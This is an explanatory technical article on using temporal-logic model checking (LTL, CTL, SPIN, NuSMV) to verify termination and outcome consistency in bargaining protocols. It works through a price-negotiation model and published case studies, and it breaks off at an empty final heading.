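# Model checking bargaining protocols: what temporal-logic verification guarantees and where it stops

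## What does it mean to model check a bargaining protocol?

A bargaining protocol is a set of rules for a negotiation: which messages each party may send at each point, and when the negotiation is over. Model checking is a technique from computer science in which a program, the model checker, takes a finite model of a system and a requirement written in temporal logic (a logic with symbols for "always" and "eventually"). The program goes through every state the model can reach and reports whether the requirement holds. If the requirement fails, the checker usually returns an example of the failure. Engineers mostly use the technique on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. On a bargaining protocol, it can determine whether two software agents haggling over a price must eventually stop, or whether one could record a sale that the other never agreed to.

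### Protocol and strategy

In the usual two-party protocol, the parties take turns. In Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and continues bargaining. In the computer science version, called the alternating offers protocol, a party may make a proposal, accept the previous one, or, unlike in Rubinstein's model, end the negotiation without a deal. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* (2020) lists no other moves. This was still the standard protocol for two parties when *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) appeared.

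These rules leave a seller to decide what to ask for. That depends on its strategy, which is how a party chooses among the moves the protocol allows. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, compare the protocol to the rules for moving chess pieces and the strategy to how a player chooses the next move. Strategies can be very crude. *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network* describes one that draws offers at random until it finds one that the agent would itself accept. Another ranks the possible offers from best to worst for the agent and works down the list. Both follow the same protocol, but they could easily reach different outcomes against the same opponent.

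Wooldridge and Parsons's *Logic for Negotiation* defines a protocol as a function from the history of a negotiation, meaning all the proposals so far in order, to the set of things that may come next. In their setting, these are rounds in which all the agents make proposals at once. If the set is empty, the negotiation has ended, though not necessarily successfully. A strategy picks one element from the set.

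A model of a bargaining protocol normally includes every move the rules permit and leaves both parties' strategies open. A requirement that holds on every path through the model therefore holds for any pair of strategies, as long as both parties keep making permitted moves. However, the model doesn't represent what either party wants.

### States, runs and two kinds of requirement

*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) describes a system by a set of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and an initial state. In a negotiation, a state records everything that affects what may happen next, such as whose turn it is, which offer is on the table and how many turns remain. A transition is a step from one state to another, and a run is one complete path through the model from its initial state.

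*Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) adds two refinements. Each state carries labels for the basic facts true in it, such as "there is a deal", and each state must have at least one successor. A finished negotiation has no next move, so the modeller gives its final state a transition back to itself, and the run continues forever without anything happening. One definition of a run therefore covers both negotiations that end and those that never do.

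Why bother with states when histories would do? Because there are too many histories. If a protocol allows *b* choices at each step, Wooldridge and Parsons point out, it has *b*^*l* histories of length *l*. Take the price protocol, in which a buyer and a seller alternate for at most T turns over K prices and may offer, accept or quit. With ten turns and ten prices there are ten billion possible sequences of offers, but only a hundred combinations of a turn number and a standing offer. If the permitted moves depend on nothing else, a checker can treat all the histories that lead to the same combination as one. (The saving has limits. Each variable, party or message queue that a modeller adds multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state explosion.)

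Requirements come in two basic kinds. A safety property is the claim that something bad never happens, for instance that the parties never finish with different records of the result. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a specific step, so a finite part of the run is enough to show it. A liveness property is the claim that something good eventually happens, for instance that every party reaches a final state. No finite part of a run can refute this, because two parties who have haggled for a thousand turns might still settle on the next one. Rewording a requirement can change its kind. "The negotiation eventually ends" is a liveness property, but "the negotiation ends within ten turns" is a safety property, because an eleventh turn refutes it. Leslie Lamport introduced the two names in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* to generalise partial correctness (if the program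 stops, its answer is right) and termination, two older ideas about ordinary programs.

### Writing requirements in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes single runs. It starts from the labels on states, joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds four operators:

- G p, "always": p is true now and in every later state.
- F p, "eventually": p is true now or in some later state.
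- X p, "next": p is true in the next state.
- p U q, "until": q becomes true at some point, and p is true in every state before that.

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes properties of the whole tree of possible futures. Each of its four temporal operators has a quantifier in front of it, either A ("on every run from here") or E ("on at least one run from here").

The table applies both logics to the price protocol with and without its turn limit. The limit is at least two turns, and there is no deal if the last turn passes without an acceptance. The label *offer* is true once someone has made an offer, *quit* once a party has quit, *deal* once the parties have settled on terms, and *end* in any final state.

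| Formula | In words | With turn limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬(deal ∧ quit) | There is never both a deal and a party that has quit | holds | holds |
| F end | The negotiation eventually ends | holds | fails |
| X (offer ∨ quit) | The first move is an offer or a withdrawal | holds | holds |
| ¬deal U offer | There is no deal until someone has made an offer | fails | fails |
| AF end | On every run, the negotiation eventually ends | holds | fails |
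| EF deal | On at least one run, the parties reach a deal | holds | holds |
| AG (¬end → EF deal) | As long as the negotiation is open, a deal is still possible | holds | holds |

The fourth row may be surprising, since nobody can accept an offer that does not exist. But U also requires that an offer is eventually made. A buyer who quits on the first move never makes one, so the formula is false on that run, although nothing has gone wrong. The modeller probably wanted (¬deal U offer) ∨ G ¬deal, which also allows runs with no deal. Mistakes like this are easy to make, and the checker tests only the formula as written.

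An LTL formula holds for a model if it is true on every run, so it has an implicit A in front of it. This is why F end and AF end get the same verdicts, and why no LTL formula is equivalent to EF deal. Suppose some LTL formula did mean "a deal is possible". The full protocol allows a deal, so the formula would be true on all of its runs. Now fix the strategies of two stubborn parties who never accept anything. Their runs are a subset of the protocol's runs, so the formula would still hold, even though they can never reach a deal. The same argument shows that "every run ends" remains true once the parties' strategies are fixed, while "some run reaches a deal" may not.

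People whose tools accept only LTL can partly work around this by checking G ¬deal ("there is never a deal"). If the check fails, the checker returns a run that contains a deal. This method does not work for the last row of the table, where a deal has to be possible from every open state. Clarke and colleagues give a formula of the same shape, AG EF start ("the system can always be restarted"), as an example of what CTL can express and LTL cannot.

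### How a checker reaches its verdict

To check a safety property, the model checker searches for a reachable state that violates it. It starts at the initial state, follows every transition, records the states it has visited and checks each new one. Because the model is finite, the search ends. If the checker finds a bad state, the path to that state proves the violation. If it has checked every reachable state without finding one, the property holds in the model. Time and memory grow in proportion to the number of reachable states, according to *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997), which describes a widely used checker for LTL.

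Checking liveness takes more than searching for a bad state, because no single state violates a liveness property. An infinite run through a finite model must revisit some state, so a violation takes the form of a path leading into a cycle. The checker can look for these cycles, which SPIN does in three steps.

1. It takes the negation of the requirement and turns it into a Büchi automaton, a small machine that reads infinite runs and accepts those that take it through one of its accepting states infinitely often. The negation of F end is G ¬end, and its automaton needs only one state, an accepting one, which it can stay in as long as the negotiation is open. For "every offer eventually gets a reply" there are two. The automaton waits in the first, moves to the second at some offer, and can remain there only while no reply comes.
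2. It combines the model with the automaton. A state of this product is a pair, one state from each, and the two move in step.
3. It searches the product for an accepting state that is reachable from the start and also from itself. If there is one, the path and the cycle together make up a run that breaks the requirement. If there is none, the requirement holds on every run.

Without a turn limit, the price protocol can loop. The buyer offers 4, the seller asks for 6, and the buyer offers 4 again, which returns the model to an earlier state. The negotiation stays open throughout the loop, so this is an accepting cycle and F end fails. With a limit, the state includes the turn number, so the first and third turns are different states even if the price is the same. There is then no cycle of open states, and F end holds. According to Holzmann, checking a simple liveness property takes about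 twice as long as a safety check and uses hardly any extra memory.

Some cycles in the model are artefacts of scheduling. If the two parties are separate programs, the model may contain a run on which the buyer's program checks for mail forever while the seller's program, which has a reply ready, never gets a turn on the processor. Modellers exclude such runs by assuming fair scheduling, which means that a party repeatedly able to move eventually does. Pnueli required something like it to prove that programs terminate, and SPIN offers a version as an option.

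For CTL formulas, the checker uses a different procedure that works backwards and marks the states where the formula is true. AF end is true in a state if the negotiation has ended there, or if AF end is true in all of that state's successors. So the checker first marks the final states, then marks every state whose successors are all marked, and repeats this second step until a round adds nothing. In the price protocol with T turns, the second round marks the states on the last turn, the third round marks those on the turn before, and round T + 1 marks the initial state. Without the turn limit, a counter-offer is always allowed, so every open state has an open successor. The second round therefore adds nothing, and only the final states are marked. For EF deal, the checker starts from the deals and marks any state with at least one marked successor, and the marks reach the initial state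 with or without the limit.

Clarke and colleagues give the running time for CTL as proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. For LTL, the time is also proportional to the size of the model, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Holzmann notes that useful LTL requirements rarely have more than two or three operators, so the practical limit is nearly always the size of the model.

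### Counterexamples and tests

A counterexample is a run that violates the formula. For a safety property, the checker only needs to show the steps up to the bad state. For a liveness property, it shows a path leading into a cycle. Clarke and Emerson's first checker did not produce counterexamples for CTL formulas, and Michael Browne added the feature to a successor in 1984. In his lecture with Emerson and Sifakis, Clarke says that the importance of this feature is impossible to overestimate and that some people use model checking only for the counterexamples.

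Testing can also find bad runs, but each test follows only one run, so a hundred successful tests don't show what happens on the others. In *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006) programmed the Contract Net protocol, an example small enough to work through by hand. In this protocol, a manager announces a task, bidders answer with a bid or a refusal, and the manager awards the task to one of them. The program is about 250 lines of MABLE, a language for software agents whose compiler produces input for SPIN. For each of two bidders, it picks a maximum task weight (8, 10 or 15) and one of five minimum rewards, which makes 225 possible starts. In the printed simulation run, one bidder refuses the task as too heavy and the other takes it at a different reward.

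They then checked the requirement that an announced task eventually goes to some agent, and they report that verifying it took about six minutes on a 500 MHz PC. It is odd that they could verify it, because the printed code contains a counterexample. The task weighs 10, and in 25 of the 225 starts both bidders have a maximum of 8, so both refuse and nobody gets the task. Perhaps they ran a slightly different program from the one they printed. A tester who tried one start at random would have an eight in nine chance of missing the problem, whereas a correct exhaustive check of that code would find it. The guarantee covers only the model, however. If the model leaves out lost messages, for example, the checker will never report a failure caused by one.

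### Where the method came from

Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs in 1977, and sorted requirements into "invariance" and "eventuality", which correspond roughly to safety and liveness. People still had to write the proofs. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson replaced these with an automatic search in 1981, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently found essentially the same method and published it in 1982 (both dates are from Clarke and Lerda's *Model Checking*). Colleagues were unimpressed at first, and Emerson remembers one reaction that the idea was "disorienting". SPIN grew out of protocol checkers that Gerard Holzmann had been building since the early 1980s. Those earlier checkers could handle only standard safety properties and a few kinds of liveness; SPIN's automata come from later work by Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper. Research on negotiating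 agents began around 2000, when Wooldridge and Parsons asked how hard it is to decide whether a protocol guarantees agreement on every history it permits. MABLE followed, and Walton's *Model Checking Agent Dialogues* used SPIN to look for failures in the protocols that govern conversations between agents. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Games of Imperfect Information* (Ballarini, Fisher and Wooldridge, 2005) encoded a variant of Rubinstein's alternating offers for a probabilistic model checker, which works with models whose transitions have probabilities.

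## How is a negotiation turned into a finite-state model?

A negotiating program may do any amount of private calculation before it makes an offer, but a model checker needs a finite list of states. The modeller makes the list finite by choosing what to leave out. The price protocol requires only a few such choices.

### The price protocol, one move at a time

The buyer moves on odd turns and the seller on even ones. The mover offers one of K prices, accepts the other party's latest offer or quits. On turn 1 the mover cannot accept, because no offer has been made. On turn T, the final turn, the mover can only accept or quit, because the other party would have no turn in which to answer a new offer.

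A state records the turn number, the last offer and the status (open, deal or no deal). It omits earlier offers because they don't affect what may happen next. If a rule barred going back on a concession, the state would also need the mover's own previous offer. With K possible offers, there could then be K² combinations on a turn instead of K.

The count is as follows:

- one opening state, with no offer on the table;
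- (T − 1)K open states, because on each of the turns 2 to T the last offer can be any of the K prices;
- K deals, one for each price;
- one state for no deal.

That makes TK + 2 states. With 100 prices and 20 turns there are 2,002, joined by 184,002 transitions.

Here is the whole model for those numbers in the input language of NuSMV, a model checker that accepts both LTL and CTL. In the code, `next(turn)` is the value of `turn` after the step, `&` means "and", and `|` means "or".

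```
MODULE main
VAR
  status : {open, deal, no_deal};
  turn   : 0..20;     -- 0 once the negotiation is over
  offer  : 0..100;    -- 0 when there is no offer
INIT
  status = open & turn = 1 & offer = 0
TRANS
    -- offer any price
    (status = open & turn < 20 & next(status) = open
       & next(turn) = turn + 1 & next(offer) > 0)
  | -- accept the last offer
    (status = open & offer > 0 & next(status) = deal
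       & next(turn) = 0 & next(offer) = offer)
  | -- quit
    (status = open & next(status) = no_deal
       & next(turn) = 0 & next(offer) = 0)
  | -- stay finished
    (status != open & next(status) = status
       & next(turn) = turn & next(offer) = offer)
```

The first rule requires only that the next offer be greater than 0, so the checker has to follow all hundred possible prices. The second and third rules set the turn back to 0, and the third also clears the offer. Without these resets, the checker would treat a deal at 60 on turn 4 and a deal at 60 on turn 5 as different states, and the model would have 5,702 states instead of 2,002.

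### Messages in transit

In this first version, both parties see every move immediately. An offer sent between two computers takes time to arrive, and until it does, the parties have different information about the negotiation. The second version of the price protocol therefore gives each party its own record of the status, the turn and the offer it is considering. It also adds two message queues, one in each direction. Both are reliable (no message is lost) and first-in-first-out (messages arrive in the order they were sent).

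Sending a message puts it at the back of a queue, and receiving takes one from the front. A party that accepts an offer records the deal as it sends the acceptance, and the other party records it on receipt. Either party may quit at any time, even when it is not its turn. The quitter records "no deal" immediately, and the other party does so when the message arrives, if it is still negotiating. A party that has finished reads and discards whatever still comes in. (An acceptance and a withdrawal can now cross in transit.)

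Two slots per queue are enough because a party that has made an offer must wait for a reply before making another. The only message it can add behind an unread offer is a withdrawal, and after that it sends nothing more.

The content of an acceptance message greatly affects the size of the model. If the message is just the word "accept", each party must store its own last offer to know what the other has accepted. The state then contains two prices while a counter-offer is in transit, and there are 182,001 states in which both parties are still negotiating. If the acceptance repeats the price, a party can discard its offer as soon as it has sent it, and the number of these states falls to 3,801. The table uses the second design and assumes at least three turns.

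| Situation | Number of states | With K = 100, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties are still negotiating | 1 + 2(T − 1)K | 3,801 |
| One has finished and the other has yet to hear | T + 1 + 4(T − 1)K | 7,621 |
| Both have finished, perhaps with unread messages | 15K + 4 | 1,504 |
| Total | 6TK + 9K + T + 6 | 12,926 |

The factor of 4 in the second row comes from four situations: an acceptance is on its way, a party is considering an offer whose proposer has already quit, a withdrawal is queued behind an offer, or an offer and a withdrawal are travelling in opposite directions. The remaining T + 1 states contain a withdrawal and no price. The model is more than six times the size of the first version, although the parties still have only three kinds of move.

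### Modelling languages and published models

Promela, the input language of SPIN, describes processes that run side by side and exchange messages over channels of fixed capacity. Modellers can write a negotiation directly in Promela, but two groups built languages for agents, MABLE and MAP, on top of it. Walton used MAP, a dialogue language, to write a bargaining protocol for a buyer and a seller.

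A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. In a coloured Petri net the tokens also carry data, such as a price or a bidder's name, and a state is one complete arrangement of tokens. *Modelling and Analysing the Contract Net Protocol* (Billington, Gupta and Gallasch, 2008) uses a coloured Petri net to model an extended contract net in which bidders send provisional bids and can revise them until the manager confirms a final one. *Towards Modeling and Simulating a Multi-party Negotiation Protocol with Colored Petri Nets* (Bacarin, van der Aalst and colleagues) models SPICA, a protocol for supply contracts. In its example, a dairy bargains with one farm over peaches, runs an auction for blueberries and has the farms vote on a milk quota.

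In Alloy, the modeller describes objects and the relations between them. The Alloy Analyzer turns this description into a Boolean formula and passes it to a solver, which looks for a counterexample. The search is exhaustive only within a scope, a maximum number of objects set by the user, so a check with up to three agents will miss a failure that needs four. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (Mirzaei and Esposito, 2014) applies Alloy to auctions without an auctioneer, in which agents pass bids to their neighbours until everyone knows the highest bid on each item.

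| Model | Prices or bids | How the parties decide | Messages | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and colleagues (MABLE) | five minimum rewards per bidder | coded rules | reliable | one round |
| Walton (MAP) | a single placeholder | free choice | reliable, read in any order | 50 cycles |
| Billington and colleagues (Petri net) | none | free choice | reliable, may change order | no limit |
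| Bacarin and colleagues (Petri net) | about three values | chance | reliable | no limit |
| Mirzaei and Esposito (Alloy) | whole numbers | interchangeable policies | an unordered set in transit | limited by the scope |

### What the simplifications hide

Most of these models contain hardly any prices. In the price protocol, no rule depends on how high an offer is, so a model with a single price has 22 states and gives the same result for termination as the one with 2,002 states. Billington and colleagues simplify in the same way when they reduce each message to its name. But a model needs at least two prices to show that the buyer has recorded a sale at 40 and the seller a sale at 60.

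Rounding causes a different problem when the parties have reservation prices (the worst price each will accept). If the seller needs at least £70.20 and the buyer will pay at most £70.80, a model in whole pounds contains no price that suits both, even though any price in that range would.

Bacarin and colleagues began with realistic values and got a state space too large to compute. They cut the values to a range such as −1 to +1 and made the decisions random, but several hours on a Pentium 4 were still not enough to compute it. They then split the protocol into separate models for bargains, ballots and auctions. They could now compute every state of the bargaining model, and of the ballot model after removing two of its four farms. The auction search was still incomplete after twelve hours and 241,569 states. Checking the parts separately can't find faults in how they fit together. One such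 fault turned up during the work, when the model in one configuration never released the token that starts the next item on the negotiation plan.

Deadlines need more care than prices. Walton's protocol lets the buyer and seller exchange proposals indefinitely. Walton reasons that a finite model requires a limit, and forces the talks to stop after 50 cycles. Length alone does not make a model infinite, though. Without its turn limit, the price protocol only has to record whose turn it is, not the number of the turn, and it shrinks to 3K + 2 states, or 302. Perhaps the way MAP handles repetition, through procedures that call themselves, made a limit necessary. In any case, the forced stop affects the result. Walton's model passed its termination check, but the protocol as written has runs that never end. (A deadline that is really part of the rules also matters to the parties, since it can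 shift bargaining power.)

Billington and colleagues kept the cycles. They showed that the negotiation can still end from every state it can reach, and concluded that the protocol terminates, given "suitable fairness assumptions". Those assumptions are strong here. In their model, the manager may provisionally reject a lone bidder, receive an updated bid and reject that too, forever. Fair scheduling doesn't rule this out, because both parties keep getting their turns, so termination requires an assumption about the manager's choices. Billington and colleagues also assume that all bids arrive before the manager decides, so they don't have to model a closing time, but their verification doesn't cover late bids. Late bids are an obvious concern in SPICA's auctions, where the notary collects answers for, say, 30 seconds.

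Queues also need a bound. By default, a Promela process that tries to send to a full channel waits until there is room. If the modeller makes the channel too short, the checker may report a deadlock that the real system doesn't have, or miss runs in which messages pile up. The modeller can work out a sufficient bound by hand, as with the two slots above, or get it from the state space. Billington and colleagues examined the state spaces for one to five bidders and found that neither channel ever held more messages than there were bidders.

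Their channels can also deliver messages out of order. This is a cautious choice because the checker also explores the runs with in-order delivery, so any property that holds on every run also holds for first-in-first-out queues. An agent in MAP may read any message in its buffer, but a Promela channel normally delivers the one at the front. Walton's translation therefore takes out all the messages, picks the first that matches and puts the rest back. None of the Promela or Petri-net models in the table loses messages.

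A MABLE message can't carry a structured description of a task, so the contract net program stores the task in a variable that every agent can see and sends only the task's number in messages. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a bidder misreads the announcement.

### Why let the parties do anything?

In MAP, decisions such as whether to accept an offer belong to procedures outside the protocol, which can be arbitrarily complicated. Walton didn't model these procedures. The translation replaces each one with a choice between "yes" and "no" that always allows both answers, and SPIN explores both. Computer scientists call such a choice nondeterministic. Unlike a coin toss, it assigns no probabilities to the options.

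The result for parties that follow no strategy also holds for any pair of strategies, because the model has a transition for every permitted move a strategy might pick. This includes strategies that are random or depend on the whole history, as when a seller raises the price after a rude offer. Every negotiation between two strategies is therefore a run of the model. If neither strategy involves chance, the pair produces only one run, which passes through at most 21 of the 2,002 states.

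For the model to work, each state must contain everything that determines which moves are permitted, but it doesn't need to include the seller's reasons for raising its price.

In the MABLE version of the contract net, by contrast, Wooldridge and colleagues wrote the decisions into the program and left only the starting values free. A bidder that can handle the task accepts if it pays the bidder's minimum reward, and otherwise asks for that minimum. A result about this program applies to bidders that follow this rule, but not to one that bluffs by asking for more than its minimum.

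Leaving the strategy open suits agents built on language models, since nobody can write down their strategies. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) specifies alternating offers as constraints on messages in A2A, a standard for communication between agents. The specification fixes the message types, the order of turns and the condition for ending, and a language model decides what to offer. The method checks individual messages during a negotiation and does not explore the state space.

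Free choice can produce false alarms. Walton's seller starts by calling a procedure that supplies the opening price. The designers had assumed that it always returns one, but the translation allowed every procedure to fail. SPIN therefore found a run in which the seller fails at the first step and the buyer waits for an offer until it times out. That run is a bug only if the real procedure can fail. Walton decided that it couldn't, and added a type of procedure to MAP that always succeeds.

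Other questions require the modeller to specify particular strategies. Mirzaei and Esposito separate the fixed mechanism of their auction from the agents' policies, such as how an agent values a bundle of items or how many it may bid on. Using the analyzer, they found that some combinations of policies never reach an allocation in which each item has a single winner. Agents who bid again on items they have already lost can also prevent agreement. If the model had left the agents' behaviour unrestricted, the analyzer would have shown that the auction can fail, but the designer would have had to work out which policies were responsible.

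The most specific option is to check the agents' own code instead of building a separate model. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, does this for contract nets with two and three agents. It extends Java PathFinder, a checker that runs a Java program on a special virtual machine and backtracks to try the alternatives. This avoids errors in translating a protocol into a model, but the result covers only those programs, and ordinary code has far more states than a protocol. To reduce the number of states, the tool stores one only when an agent has completed a full cycle of reasoning. On an example with a single agent that picks up a block, the optimised version visited 11 states in 4 seconds, compared with 11,080 in about seven minutes for plain Java PathFinder. The user has to make sure that the requirement doesn't depend on anything that happens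 in the middle of a cycle, because the tool doesn't detect it.

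## How are termination and agreement written as formulas?

A temporal formula can refer only to what the model records. In the price protocol with message queues, each party keeps its own record, so the labels come in pairs. The label b_done is true once the buyer has finished, and s_done is true once the seller has. The variables b_out and s_out hold the deal price each party has recorded, or "none" if it hasn't recorded a deal. The buyer's reservation price is r_b, and the seller's is r_s.

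Three more labels describe offers and deals. The label *offer_p* is true while an offer at price p is in transit or awaiting a decision. The label *deal_p* is true once at least one party has recorded a deal at p, and *deal* is true once both parties have recorded a deal at the same price.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Termination | F (b_done ∧ s_done) |
| Outcome consistency | G ((b_done ∧ s_done) → b_out = s_out) |
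| A deal only at a price someone offered | (¬deal_p U offer_p) ∨ G ¬deal_p, for each price p |
| No deal beyond a reservation price | G ((b_out ≠ none → b_out ≤ r_b) ∧ (s_out ≠ none → s_out ≥ r_s)) |
| A deal is possible | EF deal |
| A deal stays possible | AG ((¬b_done ∧ ¬s_done) → EF deal) |

### What each formula requires

A party that has finished stays finished, so the termination formula doesn't require both to finish at the same moment. A weaker version, AG EF (b_done ∧ s_done), requires only that both parties can still finish from any reachable state. Without its turn limit, the price protocol satisfies the weaker version but not the stronger one. Billington and colleagues also established the weaker version for their contract net, so they needed fairness assumptions to conclude that it terminates.

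The consistency formula needs the condition before the arrow because the parties record a deal at different moments. Without it, the formula would be G (b_out = s_out), which fails on every run with a deal. Even with the condition, the formula still allows a run in which the seller never hears about the deal and waits forever. *Ensuring consistency on the joint beliefs of interacting agents* (Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings, 2003) describes two mismatches, in which some agents believe they have a deal while others believe either that it was rejected or that they are still bargaining. Outcome consistency rules out the first mismatch, and termination ensures that the second doesn't last.

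If a model has few final states, the modeller can also compare the records by eye. The contract net model of Billington and colleagues has 934 states with three bidders, but only four are final. In one of them nobody gets the contract, and in each of the other three a different bidder gets it. The manager's record matches the bidders' records in all four.

The third formula puts two events in order. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio, 2011) uses LTL constraints of this kind, such as "paid before sent", and defines them on facts instead of actions. If a shop that took only cash starts to accept cards, the constraint doesn't have to change, because either form of payment makes "paid" true. The third formula refers to past offers, but the model doesn't need to store them, because the automaton that the checker builds from the formula tracks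 whether *offer_p* has been true.

This formula allows deals at old offers. If the seller asks for 55 and later for 60, a deal at 55 still satisfies it. The first version of the price protocol, in which the state includes the last offer, allows a stricter formula: G ((open ∧ X deal_p) → last_p). *Open* means that the negotiation is ongoing, and *last_p* means that the last offer was p. A deal at 55 violates this formula unless 55 was the last offer.

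The reservation-price formula fails in the price protocol as it stands, because the rules allow a buyer with a limit of 50 to offer 51, and the seller to accept. To make it hold, the modeller has to restrict the parties' strategies so that the buyer never offers or accepts more than r_b and the seller never offers or accepts less than r_s. These restrictions affect the last formula in the table. Suppose the buyer makes an offer below r_s on turn 19 of 20. The seller can't accept it and has no turn left for a counter-offer, so a deal is no longer possible even though both parties are still negotiating.

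The last two formulas need CTL, and their failures are harder to illustrate. If EF deal fails, no single run shows why, because the formula fails only when none of the runs contains a deal. Rensink (2026), in *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples*, notes that explaining why a CTL formula fails can require part of the model's branching structure. For the last formula, a checker can show the path to a state that cannot reach a deal, but the path alone doesn't prove that a deal is unreachable from that state.

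### True for the wrong reason

If a protocol allows each party only to quit, every negotiation ends and both parties always record "none", so termination and outcome consistency hold. The protocol is useless because it can never produce a deal, but only the check of EF deal fails.

The formulas about offered prices and reservation prices also hold for this protocol, but only vacuously, because it never produces a deal that could violate them. An implication "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so G (p → q) is vacuously true in a model where p never happens. Outcome consistency would be vacuous too if the parties never finished, but in this protocol both finish and their records match.

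The reservation prices can also make a formula vacuously true. If the buyer will pay at most 50 and the seller wants at least 60, and both stick to these limits, then no run contains a deal and the reservation-price formula holds vacuously. EF deal fails again, but this time because the limits are incompatible, not because of a flaw in the protocol.

The problem is easy to miss when operators are nested. In the workshop volume *Agent Communication 2010*, El-Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues checked NetBill, a protocol for buying goods such as software or journal articles. They wanted to verify that a merchant who withdraws or fails to deliver eventually refunds the customer. Their formula has the form AF ((withdraw ∨ not_deliver) → AF refund). In the initial state the merchant has done neither, so the implication is vacuously true there. AF requires only one such state on each run, so the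 formula holds even if the merchant keeps the money. Replacing the first AF with AG would give the intended requirement. Their reachability formula, AF EF deliver, works because it is equivalent to EF deliver, NetBill's counterpart of EF deal.

A simple precaution is to check that EF p also holds for every formula of the form G (p → q). Billington and colleagues similarly checked the rules of their model for transitions that can never occur. They found three such transitions with one bidder, all for dealing with other bidders, and none with three or more bidders.

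### When an acceptance and a withdrawal cross

Outcome consistency fails for the price protocol with queues. Here is a counterexample:

1. The buyer offers 40, and the seller reads the offer.
2. The seller offers 60, and the buyer reads the offer.
3. The buyer sends an acceptance and records a deal at 60.
4. Before the acceptance arrives, the seller sends a withdrawal and records no deal.
5. Each party reads the other's message and discards it, having already finished.

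From step 4 onwards, b_done and s_done are both true, but b_out is 60 and s_out is "none". Both parties have followed the rules, and the queues have delivered every message in order. A checker that looks for the shortest violation would find a shorter trace that omits the seller's first offer. In that trace, the buyer makes an offer, the seller accepts, and the buyer quits while the acceptance is in transit.

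Published standards can have similar faults. In *Inconsistency in BAwCC protocol*, Ravn, Srba and Vighio reported one in a web-services protocol to the standards body OASIS. A coordinator sends a participant "Complete" and then "Cancel", but "Cancel" arrives first. The participant replies "Canceled" and ends its part, then receives the late "Complete" and replies "Fail". These replies also arrive in the wrong order, which leaves the coordinator in an invalid state. This failure depends on messages arriving out of order, which the protocol should have been able to handle, whereas the price protocol fails even when messages arrive in order.

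One repair is to make offers binding, so that a party that has made an offer may not quit until it has read the answer. In step 4 the seller must then wait, so it will read the acceptance and record 60 too. Outcome consistency then holds on every run, because a party whose offer is accepted is always still there to read the acceptance.

If every step of the model sends or reads a message, the turn limit still forces every run to end. But a real program waiting for an answer may repeatedly check an empty inbox, and modelling these checks adds a loop. Under the old rules, the seller's program could leave the loop by quitting after, say, a thousand checks. Now it can leave only if the buyer answers, so termination depends on fair scheduling.

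In LTL, the modeller can put the fair scheduling assumption in front of the requirement:

(G F b_able → G F b_moves) → F (b_done ∧ s_done)

The label *b_able* is true when the buyer can do something other than wait, and *b_moves* is true when the buyer does so. G F means "infinitely often", so the formula requires termination only on runs where the scheduling is fair to the buyer. The seller needs the same assumption. CTL can't express these fairness assumptions, so CTL checkers usually let the user specify separately which runs count as fair.

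Like the contract net of Billington and colleagues, NetBill instead needs an assumption about the parties' choices. Two banks in NetBill could otherwise delegate the duty to pay to each other forever, so El-Menshawy and colleagues considered only runs with infinitely many states in which the bank is not delegating.

### Who has to wait?

Fair scheduling is a reasonable assumption for two programs on the same computer, but less so if the buyer's program belongs to another company, which could read the offer of 60 and never reply. The seller would then still be bound by its offer. The obvious solution is a timeout that lets the seller withdraw the offer if it hasn't received an answer within, say, 30 seconds.

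The price protocol has no clock, so the simplest way to model a timeout is to let it happen at any moment while the seller is waiting. But the seller can then time out while the buyer's acceptance is in transit. This move caused the original problem, so the checker finds the same counterexample.

*Mixed Choice in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* (Bocchi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in general. In a mixed choice, a party can either send or receive a message, and the other party may be sending at the same time. The paper points out that such choices inherently create a race. Session types describe protocols in a form that lets a tool check the programs that follow them. According to *Timeout Asynchronous Session Types* (Pears, Bocchi and colleagues, 2024), session types long excluded mixed choices when messages take time to arrive, so they couldn't fully describe timeouts.

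Pears and colleagues allow mixed choices but use timing constraints to keep them safe. Suppose that in the price protocol a message takes at most 5 seconds and the buyer must answer within 20 seconds of receiving an offer. Any answer then reaches the seller within 30 seconds of sending the offer, so a seller who waits 31 seconds can't miss an acceptance. This method requires a known maximum delay and a model with clocks.

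Another approach is to add a confirmation message. The buyer sends its acceptance but doesn't record a deal yet. If the seller reads the acceptance before timing out, it records the deal and sends a confirmation, and the buyer records the deal when the confirmation arrives. If the seller has already timed out, it discards the acceptance, and the buyer reads the withdrawal and records no deal. The records match in both cases.

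However, this works only if the buyer is willing to wait. Suppose the buyer may also time out after sending its acceptance. The seller could then record a deal and send the confirmation just as the buyer gives up, and the records would differ again. A second confirmation, from the buyer to the seller, would not remove the problem, because the seller would then have to wait for it. Someone has to decide first, and the other party can't leave until it knows the decision. (If the queues can lose messages, it may never find out.)

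Bocchi and colleagues build this asymmetry into their protocols. One party, called the observer, settles the choice. The others may carry on provisionally, but they commit only after a message that depends on the observer's decision, and their software discards messages that the decision has made obsolete. Bocchi and colleagues' tool rejects a protocol if a party could finish without committing. The buyer in the original price protocol did essentially that, because it recorded a deal when it sent its acceptance.

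With the confirmation, the party that made the offer is the observer. This favors that party, because a buyer who has accepted the seller's offer of 60 must wait while the seller can still withdraw.

### Refuting the wrong negation

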